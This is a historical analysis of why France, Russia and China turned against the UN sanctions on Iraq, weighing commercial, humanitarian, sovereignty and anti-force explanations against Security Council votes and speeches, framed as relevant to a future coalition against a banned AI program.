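# Why France, Russia and China opposed the Iraq sanctions: commercial interest, humanitarian principle, and what each implies for a coalition against an AI program

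## The sanctions on Iraq and the Council members who turned against them

The United Nations embargoed almost all trade with Iraq from August 1990 until May 2003. China, France and the Soviet Union voted for the embargo. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the end of 1991, and by the mid-1990s Russia, China and France wanted to ease or end the embargo, while the United Kingdom and the United States kept it in place. It ended only after an American-led invasion removed the Iraqi government.

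Historians and former officials still disagree about why the three governments changed their position. The answer matters beyond Iraq because any group of states that tries to restrain a country for years has to keep its own members enforcing the measure. That would include a coalition against an AI program, meaning an effort that a state runs or shelters to build AI systems that an international agreement forbids or limits.

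### Resolutions 661 and 687

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member state, adopted *Resolution 661* (1990), which banned nearly all trade and financial dealings with Iraq. The Council has ten members elected for two-year terms and five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) that each have a veto. The official record of the vote shows that thirteen members, including all five permanent members, voted in favour, while Cuba and Yemen abstained.

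The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions in 1990 to get Iraq out of Kuwait. A military coalition did that in February 1991, and on 3 April the Council gave the sanctions a different purpose. Its *Resolution 687* (1991) set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to respect its border with Kuwait, pay compensation, and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. Twelve members, again including the three later opponents, voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

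The Council set different rules for ending different parts of the embargo, and much of the later quarrel was over their wording. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraq's exports, which were mostly oil, would "have no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps in paragraphs 8 to 13. Under paragraph 21, the Council promised only to review the ban on Iraq's imports every sixty days and then decide whether to reduce or lift it. Each review would consider the Iraqi government's "policies and practices" and its record on all relevant resolutions. A separate paragraph kept the ban on arms sales in place until the Council decided otherwise.

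An Iraqi official reading paragraph 22 in 1991 could fairly have concluded that disarmament would restore the oil trade, but the paragraph also required the Council's agreement.

### The reverse veto

Neither resolution had an end date. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), the American law professor Jean Galbraith explains the consequence using the legal scholar David Caron's term "reverse veto".

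A resolution without an expiry clause stays in force until the Council passes another to end it, which takes nine votes and no veto. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the Iraq sanctions in August 1990, but once the sanctions were in force, any one of the five could keep them there, even if the other fourteen Council members wanted to lift them. Often a permanent member need not even cast its veto, because there is little point in putting forward a resolution that everyone expects to be vetoed.

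The Council loosened the sanctions on Iraq several times after the war, but it could do so only on terms that Washington would accept. Galbraith, who uses Iraq as one of her examples, slightly overstates the case when she writes that the American reverse veto prevented the Council from lessening the sanctions.

Paragraph 22 did not avoid the problem in practice. It mentioned the Council's agreement and not a new resolution, but the Council could not agree on a matter of this kind over a permanent member's objection. Sarah Graham-Brown, writing in 1995 for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, quoted an earlier assessment by Ian Johnstone that nothing could change until all five permanent members decided that the aims, "as defined by each of them", had been met. Russia, France and China held that Iraq was close to satisfying paragraph 22, while the United States and Britain insisted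 on compliance with all relevant resolutions, the broader test from paragraph 21. Some members took that phrase to include Resolution 688, on the Iraqi government's treatment of its own population. France argued that Iraq had to comply only with resolutions adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, and that Resolution 688 was not one of them. American officials did not think the Iraqi government could stop repressing its people and remain in power, so on their reading the embargo would probably last as long as Saddam Hussein's rule.

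A permanent member that wanted the sanctions to end had few options. It could argue for its reading of paragraph 22, propose lifting the embargo, abstain when the Council voted on new measures, or enforce the existing ones laxly. Its veto could stop the Council from adding to the sanctions or redesigning them, but it could not end the sanctions already in place. Vetoing one of the regular renewals of the Oil-for-Food Programme, which later let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian goods, would have left Iraq worse off, because the Programme was an exception to an embargo that would have remained. This is probably part of the reason France, Russia and China never vetoed a resolution on the Iraq sanctions.

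An expiry date, or sunset clause, would have put the burden on the supporters of the sanctions, who would have needed nine votes and no veto to renew them each time. The Council set a one-year limit of this kind on certain sanctions on Liberia in 2001. Galbraith focuses mainly on a more elaborate device from the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear activities. The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any state in the agreement could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them off. The negotiators had recognized that a government worried about Iranian cheating could not count on getting the votes for new sanctions later.

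### The 661 Committee and the Oil-for-Food Programme

The 661 Committee, on which every Council member had a seat, ran the sanctions day to day. The fullest account of how it worked is the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), which came out of an investigation led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. At its second meeting, in August 1990, the 661 Committee decided to work by consensus, which meant that even an elected member could block a decision. The reason is unclear from the minutes, and the Council itself has no such rule. The permanent members still dominated. One former chairman described his role as "most miserable", and another recalled that his job was to bridge the gap among the five permanent members. All of the committee's meetings were closed to the public.

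Consensus had its most visible effect on supply contracts. Under the Committee's "no-objection" procedure, a contract went ahead unless a member objected within two days for food and medicine, or seven days for other goods. Such an objection was called a hold. According to *Iraq*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service report, the United States often placed holds on dual-use goods, meaning civilian items with possible military uses. After weapons inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the UN staff who tracked such goods there had no training in weapons inspection, and both the United States and Britain placed many holds.

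The same rule let any one member stop the Committee from acting on a report of smuggling, and the Committee's rules required it to look into such reports only when they involved illegal arms trafficking. In January 1999 Celso Amorim of Brazil, then president of the Council, circulated proposals for sanctions committees to clarify every alleged violation. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no sign in the meeting notes that the 661 Committee had discussed the proposals.

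Resolution 687 had already allowed food into Iraq, but Iraq had almost no lawful oil income to pay for it. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months for civilian supplies. Iraq refused, calling the offer too limited and an infringement of its sovereignty, and living conditions worsened sharply over the next four years. In April 1995, Resolution 986 raised the amount to $2 billion, and Iraq accepted the following year. The first oil left in December 1996 and the first goods arrived in March 1997. The Council more than doubled the ceiling in February 1998 and removed it in December 1999.

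Lawful buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN-controlled account at the New York branch of a French bank, Banque Nationale de Paris, to keep the money out of Iraqi hands. At first 53 per cent of the money, and later 59 per cent, was for goods for central and southern Iraq, and 13 per cent was for the Kurdish north. Between 25 and 30 per cent went to compensate victims of the invasion of Kuwait. The small remainder covered the UN's costs, including weapons inspection.

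Iraq chose whom it traded with under the Oil-for-Food Programme. In 1991 the UN Secretary-General had advised that it would be "highly unusual" for the UN to trade in oil itself and that Iraq's normal marketing would be more efficient, and the Council built the Programme on that assumption. A company that wanted Iraqi oil negotiated with Iraq's state oil marketing organisation, and UN overseers then checked the price formula and the quantity. A company that wanted to sell goods signed a contract with an Iraqi ministry, and its country's mission to the UN forwarded the paperwork for review. UN agencies did most of the buying only in the Kurdish north. By 2003 Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought goods from about 5,700, and it used this business as political leverage.

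### Weapons inspections and the course of events

Because paragraph 22 depended on disarmament, the permanent members argued over the weapons inspectors' evidence. The Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and gave the nuclear file to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the autumn of 1994 UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, reported that his monitoring system was in place and being tested, but that he doubted Iraq had told the whole truth about its past programmes. MERIP noted at the time that each side could cite him in support.

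| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1990 | Iraq invades Kuwait; the Council adopts Resolution 661. |
| April 1991 | After Iraq's defeat, the Council ties the oil embargo to disarmament in Resolution 687. |
| 1994 | The first open signs of division appear. Iraq presses for a full end to sanctions, with French and Russian encouragement. It moves troops towards Kuwait in October and recognises Kuwait's border in November. |
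| January 1995 | France resumes low-level diplomatic relations with Iraq. |
| December 1996 | Oil sales begin under the Oil-for-Food Programme. |
| October–November 1997 | Iraq orders UNSCOM's American inspectors out, then readmits them after Russian mediation. |
| February 1998 | Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiates access for inspectors to eight presidential sites. |
| August–October 1998 | Iraq halts cooperation with UNSCOM in stages. |
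| December 1998 | The inspectors withdraw, and American and British aircraft and missiles strike Iraq for four days. |
| December 1999 | The Council replaces UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, in Resolution 1284. |
| 2001 | Britain and the United States propose revised sanctions, to free most civilian trade while tightening controls on military goods. |
| May 2002 | The Council adopts a list of goods that still need review and frees other civilian goods from Committee review. |
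| November 2002 | UNMOVIC's inspectors enter Iraq. |
| March 2003 | The United States and its allies invade. In May the Council ends the economic sanctions. |

The end of the oil embargo depended on a finding that Iraq had disarmed, but from December 1998 to November 2002 the UN had no disarmament inspectors in the country to make one. Resolution 1284 also offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated fully with UNMOVIC. As the Congressional Research Service read the resolution, the Council would have had to vote to begin the suspension. It would also have had to renew the suspension every 120 days, so a permanent member that disliked the result could have used the reverse veto here too, bringing the sanctions back by refusing to renew.

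### What "opposition" covered

In 1994 France and Russia led the opposition to the sanctions, and China generally supported them. The three governments also opposed the sanctions in different ways, some much more significant than others.

The mildest form of opposition was a speech or statement criticising the sanctions, which did not change them. A government could also abstain, but under the Council's practice a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. If nine other members vote yes, the measure passes and binds the abstainer too. Proposing to lift the oil embargo went further because it committed a government to a definite alternative, but no such proposal could pass while the United States or Britain objected.

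Tolerating evasion was a different kind of conduct, because it could change what Iraq earned and received while the sanctions were still formally in force. A government might overlook sanctions-breaking by its own firms, or decline to support action in the 661 Committee after reports of smuggling. This conduct is the hardest to interpret, because a government that tolerated smuggling did not necessarily want the sanctions to end. The United States, the sanctions' strongest defender, tolerated it too. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States and other Council members knew of billions of dollars in Iraqi oil sales to neighbouring countries outside the Programme and took no action to punish the buyers. Successive American administrations issued yearly waivers to spare Jordan and Turkey the penalties that US law attached to that trade.

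## Four explanations and the conduct each one predicts

A government might have criticised the embargo, abstained on new measures or overlooked smuggling for any of the four reasons that writers on Iraq usually give: money, the suffering of civilians, respect for sovereignty, and resistance to American military power. Each explanation also predicts some conduct that the others do not, and only that conduct can show which is right.

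### The commercial explanation

Stephen Grummon, an analyst on leave from the US State Department, gave an early version of the commercial explanation in the Washington Institute's *Russian and French Policy Toward Iraq*. He wrote in October 1994, just after Iraq had moved some 70,000 troops towards Kuwait. He argued that France and Russia wanted markets in the Gulf and that Iraq was the last large one still open. American companies dominated the Arabian peninsula, where recent Boeing and AT&T deals had shut out European firms, and Germany was gaining a similar position in Iran. Iraq also owed both countries money. By early 1995, according to MERIP, France and Russia were discussing terms for exploring new oil fields in southern Iraq.

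Russia had a lot of money at stake. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) value the development contract that Iraq offered the Russian oil company Lukoil at some $12 billion, and Iraq's state debt to Russia at about $8 billion. Russia could not collect on either while the sanctions lasted.

A second version of the commercial explanation concerns private gains to firms and politicians, rather than the state's interest in debts, oil fields and exports. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq assigned quantities of oil, called allocations, to companies and people it chose, who could profit by passing the oil on to a trader. A government might resist tighter controls to protect a few influential beneficiaries, even if the country gained little.

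The two versions imply different conduct. A creditor or an oil company waiting to develop a field needs the sanctions to end. A politician with an allocation benefits as long as the Programme lasts, and has more to fear from an inquiry into prices or smuggling. France and Russia already opposed the sanctions two years before the Programme's first oil sales, so allocations cannot have started the opposition, though they may have hardened it later.

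Commercial interest alone was not enough to turn a government against the embargo. MERIP found that British and American businesses also wanted to return to Iraq, though less so than businesses in continental Europe, yet the British and American governments kept supporting the embargo. The commercial explanation therefore also requires that France and Russia had more at stake than Britain and the United States, or weaker reasons to keep the sanctions.

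### The humanitarian explanation

The humanitarian explanation is that the three governments came to see the harm to Iraqi civilians as indefensible. In Global Policy Forum's *Iraq Sanctions* (2002), a group of church, aid and research organisations argued at length against the embargo and said the Security Council had known what harm it would do. In March 1991 a UN envoy, Martti Ahtisaari, reported that the war had wrecked most of what modern life in Iraq depended on. Four months later another envoy, Sadruddin Aga Khan, put the cost of restoring pre-war conditions at $22 billion. The Oil-for-Food Programme brought in goods worth less than $200 per person a year, and by 2002 less than 60 per cent of what Iraq had ordered under it had arrived. Two of the UN's humanitarian coordinators resigned in protest. In 1995 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked whether the suffering of vulnerable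 groups was "a legitimate means of exerting pressure" on rulers who were unlikely to be affected by it.

All of this is an argument against the sanctions, but it does not show why officials in Paris, Moscow or Beijing opposed them. Global Policy Forum itself suspected that commercial interests, above all in Iraq's oil, lay behind much of the policymaking. The humanitarian explanation holds only if officials in the three capitals believed the reports of suffering, accurate or not, and acted on them.

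A government concerned for civilians should also have criticized Iraq, which in 1991 rejected the Council's first offer to let it sell oil to pay for civilian supplies. Global Policy Forum called for an end to the embargo but also held the Iraqi government responsible for its wars, its repression and its unfair use of the resources it had. A government that condemned the embargo but excused Iraq's part in the suffering would fit the humanitarian explanation less well.

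### The sovereignty explanation

A government that cares about sovereignty can support an embargo meant to reverse one state's conquest of another, so the votes of August 1990 are not evidence against this explanation. Such a government objects to open-ended outside control, which the embargo became after the war.

Grummon described French and Russian views of this kind in 1994. Both governments seemed to have concluded that Saddam Hussein's government held power legitimately and was not about to fall. They wanted what Grummon called an "end game", in which Iraq would get relief from particular sanctions by meeting the requirements attached to them. They did not ask the Council to drop its demands. Grummon expected that in November the United States would argue for an open-ended trial of the weapons monitoring system, while France and Russia would argue for a fixed period, preferably six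 months.

Of the three states, China fits the sovereignty explanation best. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, China held that sovereignty should remain inviolable because it protects the weak, according to T. V. Paul's *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005). China and Russia also faced separatists or territorial disputes of their own, in Tibet, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Chechnya, and did not want the bombing to become a precedent for outsiders to intervene there. A government can therefore defend another country's sovereignty for selfish reasons that have nothing to do with contracts.

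This explanation is hard to separate from resistance to American power. Paul cites a study by Russell Ong in which China valued the sovereignty norm partly as a way to counter American dominance. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* describes a similar pattern in more recent disputes, with Russia and China often calling UN sanctions instruments of Western power, but only when they dislike them. A government that applies a principle this selectively is probably deciding when to apply it on other grounds.

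### Opposition to force and the soft balancing debate

American policy towards Iraq combined the embargo with no-fly zones, air strikes and, later, open plans for regime change. A government could have opposed the embargo as part of a wider effort to stop the United States from using force or dominating other states without the Council's approval. Josef Joffe, whom Brooks and Wohlforth quote, thought France, Germany and Russia acted over Iraq "to contain and constrain American power", not to save Saddam Hussein.

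In 2005 several political scientists debated a theory behind this view. Traditional balance of power theory holds that states respond to a dominant power by building up arms and forming alliances, which these writers call hard balancing. No such alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that the major powers had instead begun using international institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military superiority. He warned that this soft balancing could turn into hard balancing if the United States kept up its aggressive unilateral policies.

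Paul argued that the balancing stayed soft because none of the other major powers feared an American invasion, and several had nuclear weapons. He expected soft balancing when American military behaviour worried other powers but did not seriously threaten their sovereignty, when the United States supplied economic and security benefits that they could not easily replace, and when it could not easily retaliate against them. The other powers' main instrument was the Security Council veto. It could not stop an American attack, but it could deny the attack legitimacy and make it harder for Washington to recruit foreign troops for the aftermath.

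Paul's two cases were Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2002–03. In March 1999 Russia and China proposed that the Council demand an immediate halt to the bombing of Yugoslavia, and lost the vote twelve to three. On 5 March 2003 France, Germany and Russia announced that they would not allow a resolution authorising force against Iraq to pass. China took the same position the next day.

Brooks and Wohlforth replied that Paul, Pape and others had not considered more ordinary explanations. A government may obstruct the United States to make money, to deal with a security problem in its own region, to please voters, or because it thinks a particular American policy is a mistake. Brooks and Wohlforth call an action soft balancing only if the government would not have taken it against a less powerful United States and expected to be safer from American power as a result. To judge this, they asked how much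 each government was willing to give up.

Russia was willing to give up very little. It voted in November 2002 for Resolution 1441, which threatened Iraq with "serious consequences", and it kept in touch with the Iraqi opposition. President Vladimir Putin joined the campaign against the war only after the French president, Jacques Chirac, had convinced him that France and Germany would lead it, which limited what Russia risked. Russian cooperation with the United States on intelligence and nuclear arms control continued throughout.

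France is a harder case, because Chirac openly connected his Iraq policy with his wish for a multipolar world. But in the autumn of 2002 France was moving towards the American position. It accepted that force might be used if the Security Council approved, readied the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, and began talks with American commanders about contributing some 15,000 troops. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that a government afraid of American power would not have offered to help legitimise the expansion of that power. In their view, France was using the Council, where it had a veto, to bargain for influence over the decision.

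In January 2003 Chirac learned that the United States would invade Iraq regardless of what the inspectors found. France still offered to voice its disapproval and stand aside if the Americans and British did not seek a second resolution. The public confrontation went ahead because Prime Minister Tony Blair believed he needed the resolution for domestic reasons.

Brooks and Wohlforth make a good case that France did not see the United States as a direct threat. But they define soft balancing more strictly than Paul, who does not require fear of attack. Much of the disagreement is about whether hard diplomatic bargaining should count as balancing, and that question is still open. Paul et al. (2025) compare soft balancing with soft law and soft power, and suggest that it may complement hard balancing as those complement hard law and hard power. Both sides agree that France wanted decisions about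 the use of force to stay in the Security Council, which is all the opposition-to-force explanation requires.

The theory is much less useful for the early 1990s. Neither Paul nor Brooks and Wohlforth test it on the sanctions, and Paul himself writes that American policy posed little threat to the major powers in the first decade after the Cold War. The theory therefore does little to explain why France and Russia broke with Washington over the embargo in 1994.

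### The predictions compared

The table shows what a government would have done if it had acted on only one motive. The commercial explanation has two rows because a state's creditors and a politician with an allocation wanted different things.

| Explanation | When opposition should begin and peak | Proposals the state should accept | Costs it should bear | Conduct where it has no money at stake |
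|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial: debt, oil fields, exports | Begins when Iraq can credibly offer repayment or contracts; rises with their value | An end to the embargo, or any reform that protects its firms' share of trade | Few; it should change sides for a better offer | Little interest in other countries' sanctions |
| Commercial: gains to firms and politicians | Rises after December 1996, with Programme business | Continuation of the Programme, with Iraq choosing its partners and little scrutiny | Some diplomatic friction, even for a small national gain | Little interest in other countries' sanctions |
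| Humanitarian | Begins with the first reports of harm in 1991; peaks when conditions are worst; eases as supplies improve | Any large relief for civilians, even if Iraq objects | Lost contracts and Iraqi anger | Similar objections to embargoes that cause similar harm |
| Sovereignty | Begins when the sanctions outlast their first purpose; changes little with living conditions | Expiry dates and fixed tests for lifting; not better supplies under permanent outside control | Friction with Washington; lost trade if Iraq accepts outside control | Objections to open-ended sanctions and intervention everywhere |
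| Opposition to force | Rises and falls with American threats and attacks, as in 1998 and 2002–03 | Inspections, and even continued sanctions, if they prevent a war | Friction with Washington; lost contracts after a war | Opposition to any attack without Council approval |

Under the explanation in the last row, a government that mainly wanted to prevent a war might have wanted to keep some sanctions, because they gave the United States an alternative to invading. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, by early 2003 Chirac strongly preferred containment and inspections to regime change. A French government could therefore have attacked the embargo in one year and defended the containment of Iraq in another without changing its motive.

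### Why most of the record fits all four

All four explanations predict that a government would call for easing the embargo. An action is evidence for one motive over another only if it was more likely under that motive. Russia might have given the same speech about hungry children whether it was worried about the children or about its $8 billion, so we can't infer its motive from the speech. The same is true of most abstentions and of doomed proposals to lift the oil embargo.

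Brooks and Wohlforth faced this problem with France. The French government disliked the American plan for Iraq and also had a long-term interest in a strong Security Council. Both pushed it towards the same policy in 2002, so Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that it was hard to say how much each had mattered. In Kosovo three years earlier, France's view of the crisis had conflicted with its interest in the Council's authority. France supported NATO's bombing, which bypassed the Council, so its view of the crisis mattered more in that case.

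The most useful evidence about the sanctions comes from cases where motives conflicted, above all from an offer that would help civilians but put contracts at risk. Contracts could be at risk because Iraq could take business away from any country that supported a measure it disliked. A government should have accepted such an offer if it cared mainly about civilians and refused it if it cared mainly about contracts. The British and American plan to revise the sanctions in 2001 came closest to this test.

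A refusal would still not prove a commercial motive. Global Policy Forum had no contracts to protect, and it called the reform that the Council adopted in May 2002 "grossly inadequate", partly because the long list of goods still subject to review would probably cause more delays. A government concerned with sovereignty could also have refused, since the plan left the Council in control of Iraq's oil money. But if a government refused and then gave way once the 661 Committee had released contracts held by that country's firms, and civilians stood to gain no more than before, money would be the likely reason for the change.

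Before the invasion, Washington offered to honour Russian oil companies' contracts with Iraq, but Russia still sided with France. A government interested only in money might have made the same choice, because the United States could keep its promise only after removing Saddam Hussein, and Putin was not sure that it would succeed. If Saddam had survived, Russia would have lost what Iraq was offering and gained nothing.

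### Stated reasons and real ones

What leaders said in public is weak evidence of why they acted. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that talk of balancing American power was easy and had many uses. A leader worried about an election would not say so, and a government seeking contracts might prefer to talk about principle. Humanitarian language was just as easy and useful. Reporters also shortened what leaders said. In March 2003 many of them quoted Chirac's remark that "we want to live in a multipolar world" but left out the rest of the sentence, which described harmonious relations among large groups of countries and the importance of the United Nations.

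A commercial interest does not prove that a government's stated reason was false. The Christian Science Monitor judged in *Driving forces in war-wary nations* (2003) that much of the French, German, Russian and Chinese opposition to the war came from genuine aversion to it, and that economic and national interests also influenced each country's position.

Because the motives were mixed, it helps to distinguish a sufficient cause, which would have produced the opposition by itself, from a contributing cause, which made it earlier, stronger or more likely. In Brooks and Wohlforth's account of 2003, opposing the war was popular in France and helped Chirac regain the lead in Europe from Germany. They think he would probably have ignored both advantages if he had believed that France should join the war. Since he already thought the war was a mistake, these advantages may have led him to fight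 it harder than was wise. Debt and contracts could likewise have strengthened an opposition to the sanctions that had other causes.

The explanation may also differ between the three countries. Before the invasion, an analyst at the Washington Institute expected France to vote according to whether a veto was the best way to restrain the American "hyper-power". A strict commitment to sovereignty cannot explain France's conduct, because it had supported an intervention in Kosovo without the Council's approval. The same analyst thought Russia's ambivalence had more to do with cash than with the morality of regime change. Russia had other reasons too, and MERIP saw Iraq as one of the places where Moscow was trying to reassert itself as a world power. China usually followed the other two on Iraq, but it had its own territorial reasons to resist outside intervention.

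A government's motives may also have changed. Grummon considered French commercial interests significant in 1994, while Brooks and Wohlforth found that analysts of French policy in 2003 did not think economic incentives important. Both judgments could be correct, because Grummon was assessing an embargo that kept French firms out of Iraq and the later analysts were assessing a war.

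## What France, Russia and China said and how they voted

Between 1994 and the end of 1999, France, Russia and China voted for most of the Council's resolutions on Iraq, including several that condemned it. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* counts 39 Council resolutions on Iraq adopted between the end of 1991 and 2002. The table lists the main ones from 1994 on. Britain and the United States voted for all of them.

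| Resolution | What the Council did | For–against–abstaining | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 949 (October 1994) | Demanded that Iraq pull back the troops it had moved towards Kuwait | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 986 (April 1995) | Made the offer that became the Oil-for-Food Programme | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1115 (June 1997) | Condemned obstruction of inspectors and warned of measures against officials | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
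| 1134 (October 1997) | Threatened to ban the travel of officials who obstructed inspectors | 10–0–5 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1137 (November 1997) | Imposed the travel ban | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1154 (March 1998) | Endorsed Annan's agreement on access and warned Iraq not to break it | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1205 (November 1998) | Condemned Iraq's halt to cooperation with UNSCOM | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
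| 1280 (3 December 1999) | Extended the Oil-for-Food Programme by one week | 11–0–3 | Did not vote | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1284 (17 December 1999) | Created UNMOVIC and offered to suspend sanctions | 11–0–4 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1382 (November 2001) | | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1409 (May 2002) | | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1441 (November 2002) | | 15–0–0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

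Council members disagreed a good deal even over resolutions that passed unanimously. In March 1998 Britain and the United States wanted the Council to warn Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it broke the agreement Kofi Annan had just negotiated. The news agency IPS reported that the vote came several days late because France, Russia and China, among others, resisted any wording that could justify an attack. All three then voted yes, and the American ambassador, Bill Richardson, repeated that Washington already had the legal authority it needed.

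Much the same happened that November. Britain, the United States and Japan sponsored a text that did not mention force, and all fifteen members voted for it. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, saw a continuing standoff despite the unanimous vote, since the United States went on preparing for military action. A yes vote from Russia or France in these years often meant only that its diplomats could accept the final wording.

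The abstentions of October 1997 are more informative because the delegates explained them at length. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus as head of UNSCOM, had reported that Iraq was still blocking some inspections. Britain, the United States and seven other members proposed that the Council start a list of the officials responsible and ban their travel if the obstruction continued. They also proposed that the Council hold no more sanctions reviews until April 1998. The UN Security Council's *3826th Meeting* (1997), the official record, contains the speeches of France, Russia and China, and those of Egypt and Kenya, which also abstained.

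### Russia

In October 1994 Russia voted to condemn Iraq's troop movements, and its foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, travelled to Baghdad during the same crisis. Grummon of the Washington Institute thought the two actions were consistent. Moscow and Paris regarded the troop movements as a single event that needed a response but had no bearing on whether Iraq was meeting the conditions for sanctions relief.

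Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, made a similar argument in October 1997. He said Iraq had accounted for almost all its banned missiles and UNSCOM had recorded the elimination of its chemical weapons plants. He added that the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no banned nuclear activity, so the Council could treat the nuclear file as closed. Lavrov admitted that questions remained about biological weapons and that Iraq's cooperation had "certain deficiencies", but he thought a few isolated incidents did not justify new sanctions.

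Lavrov also complained that the sponsors had refused to mention the nuclear agency's report and had reworded the test of "substantial compliance" that the Council had set in June. He objected that they wanted a blacklist of officials before the Council had decided whether to punish anyone. Russia held that international law bound the Council too, he said, although some people believed the Council could set whatever legal standards it liked.

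Some members had cited Iraq's progress, pointing out that it had blocked only six of 670 inspections. Richardson ridiculed this argument, replying that by the same logic a man who walked into a bank 670 times and robbed it six times would be a "substantially law-abiding" citizen. His reply didn't answer Lavrov's complaint about the nuclear file. The agency responsible for that file had reported in Iraq's favour, and the sponsors had left its report out.

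Three weeks later, after Iraq had ordered UNSCOM's American inspectors to leave, Russia voted to impose the travel ban that it had earlier declined to threaten. Lavrov explained that the Council had "no other way out", as quoted in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter of the British public inquiry into the Iraq war. He insisted that the resolution did not authorise force, and he promised to return to the question of giving Iraq credit for its disarmament once the crisis was over.

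This change of vote suggests that Russia's argument about compliance was more than a pretext. In October Lavrov had said the obstruction was too minor to punish. When Iraq then did something major, Russia voted for a travel ban on some officials, although the ban would have passed even if Russia had abstained again. The evidence is limited, though, because the ban did not threaten any Russian contract or debt.

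In December 1999 Russia abstained on the one-week extension of the Oil-for-Food Programme because, it said, the resolution did not properly address the humanitarian crisis or set a timetable for a comprehensive settlement. This was a different argument from the one in Lavrov's October 1997 speech, which did not mention civilian suffering.

### France

France's ambassador, Alain Dejammet, gave the mildest of the three explanations in October 1997, describing the abstention as a judgement on the wording. UNSCOM had reported progress, and Butler had not asked for immediate sanctions. France thought the text might give the impression that new sanctions were already under way, and might lead to the listing of people who had not caused the obstruction. Dejammet also wanted the Council to offer some encouragement, "however modest", for further cooperation, and regretted that the sponsors would not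 spend a little more time on the draft.

Dejammet's main theme was the Council's unity, which he thought gave the inspectors their authority. This is an odd reason to abstain, since France could have made the vote more united by voting yes. Presumably he meant that the sponsors should have given way, and Kenya made the same complaint. He praised the resolution for respecting the "sovereignty of the Council" in making its own decisions, but did not mention Iraq's sovereignty.

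France went furthest in December 1999, when it refused to take part in a vote on extending the Oil-for-Food Programme by one week. The Council normally renewed the programme for six months at a time, but in November it had renewed it for only two weeks, which Global Policy Forum took to be an attempt to force agreement on a wider resolution. The one-week extension followed on 3 December. France said the text was impracticable and was a means of putting pressure on other members. The United Nations' *Security Council extends oil-for-food programme for Iraq by one week* (1999) lists eleven votes in favour and three abstentions, which leaves one of the Council's fifteen members unaccounted for. Some press summaries called France's refusal an abstention, and like an abstention it did not block the resolution.

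The French Foreign Ministry was angrier than France's ambassador had been two years before. According to Reuters' *Iraq Vote Discredits United Nations* (1999), it called the terms "deliberately unrealistic" and said the resolution would do nothing for Iraq's "catastrophic" humanitarian situation. France had a point about practicality, since a buyer could hardly arrange and load a cargo in a week. Iraq had also stopped exporting oil in November to protest the short extensions, so civilians stood to lose from the dispute.

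### China

China spoke most often about Iraq's rights. In a 1995 statement it expressed concern for Iraq's population and respect for the country's sovereignty and territorial integrity. In October 1997 its delegate, Liu Jieyi, told the Council that Iraq should carry out the resolutions in full, but that the Council should respect Iraq's sovereignty, independence, territorial integrity and "reasonable security concerns". In the November debate China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, used nearly the same words. He added the proverb that three feet of ice do not form in one cold day, to suggest that Iraq was not solely to blame for the crisis.

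Liu also argued more generally that China was never in favour of imposing sanctions "indiscriminately" or using them as a threat, because experience showed that this was counterproductive. Neither Lavrov nor Dejammet objected so broadly. Russia complained about how the sponsors had drafted this blacklist, and France about the ambiguity of certain paragraphs, so better drafting might in principle have satisfied them both. Wording that would have satisfied China is harder to imagine, although China too complained that the sponsors had rejected amendments.

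Yet China voted for the travel ban in November. It evidently treated its principle as a preference, which it would set aside when Iraq had openly defied the Council and no other permanent member was holding out. In December 1999 it abstained alongside Russia, saying the one-week extension would not meet the humanitarian needs of the Iraqi people.

### The 1999 proposals

The American and British air strikes of December 1998 ended the inspections and forced the Council to consider what should replace them. On the night the strikes began, the Council had two reports before it. The nuclear agency wrote that Iraq had "provided the necessary level of cooperation" for its recent work, while Butler reported that UNSCOM had not received full cooperation (summarised in United Nations, 1998). Within days Russia, France and China called for Butler's removal, but the United States refused.

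Proposals followed quickly. The press archive in Global Policy Forum's *UN Security Council* gives the sequence:

- In mid-January 1999 France proposed ending the oil embargo and setting up a new system to monitor Iraq's weapons.
- A few days later Russia presented its own plan to end the embargo and replace UNSCOM. It wanted the UN to have more control over inspections, amid wider frustration with American influence over Butler and his team.
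- By May Russia had put forward a draft resolution, with French and Chinese support, to lift the oil embargo as soon as a monitoring system was in place.
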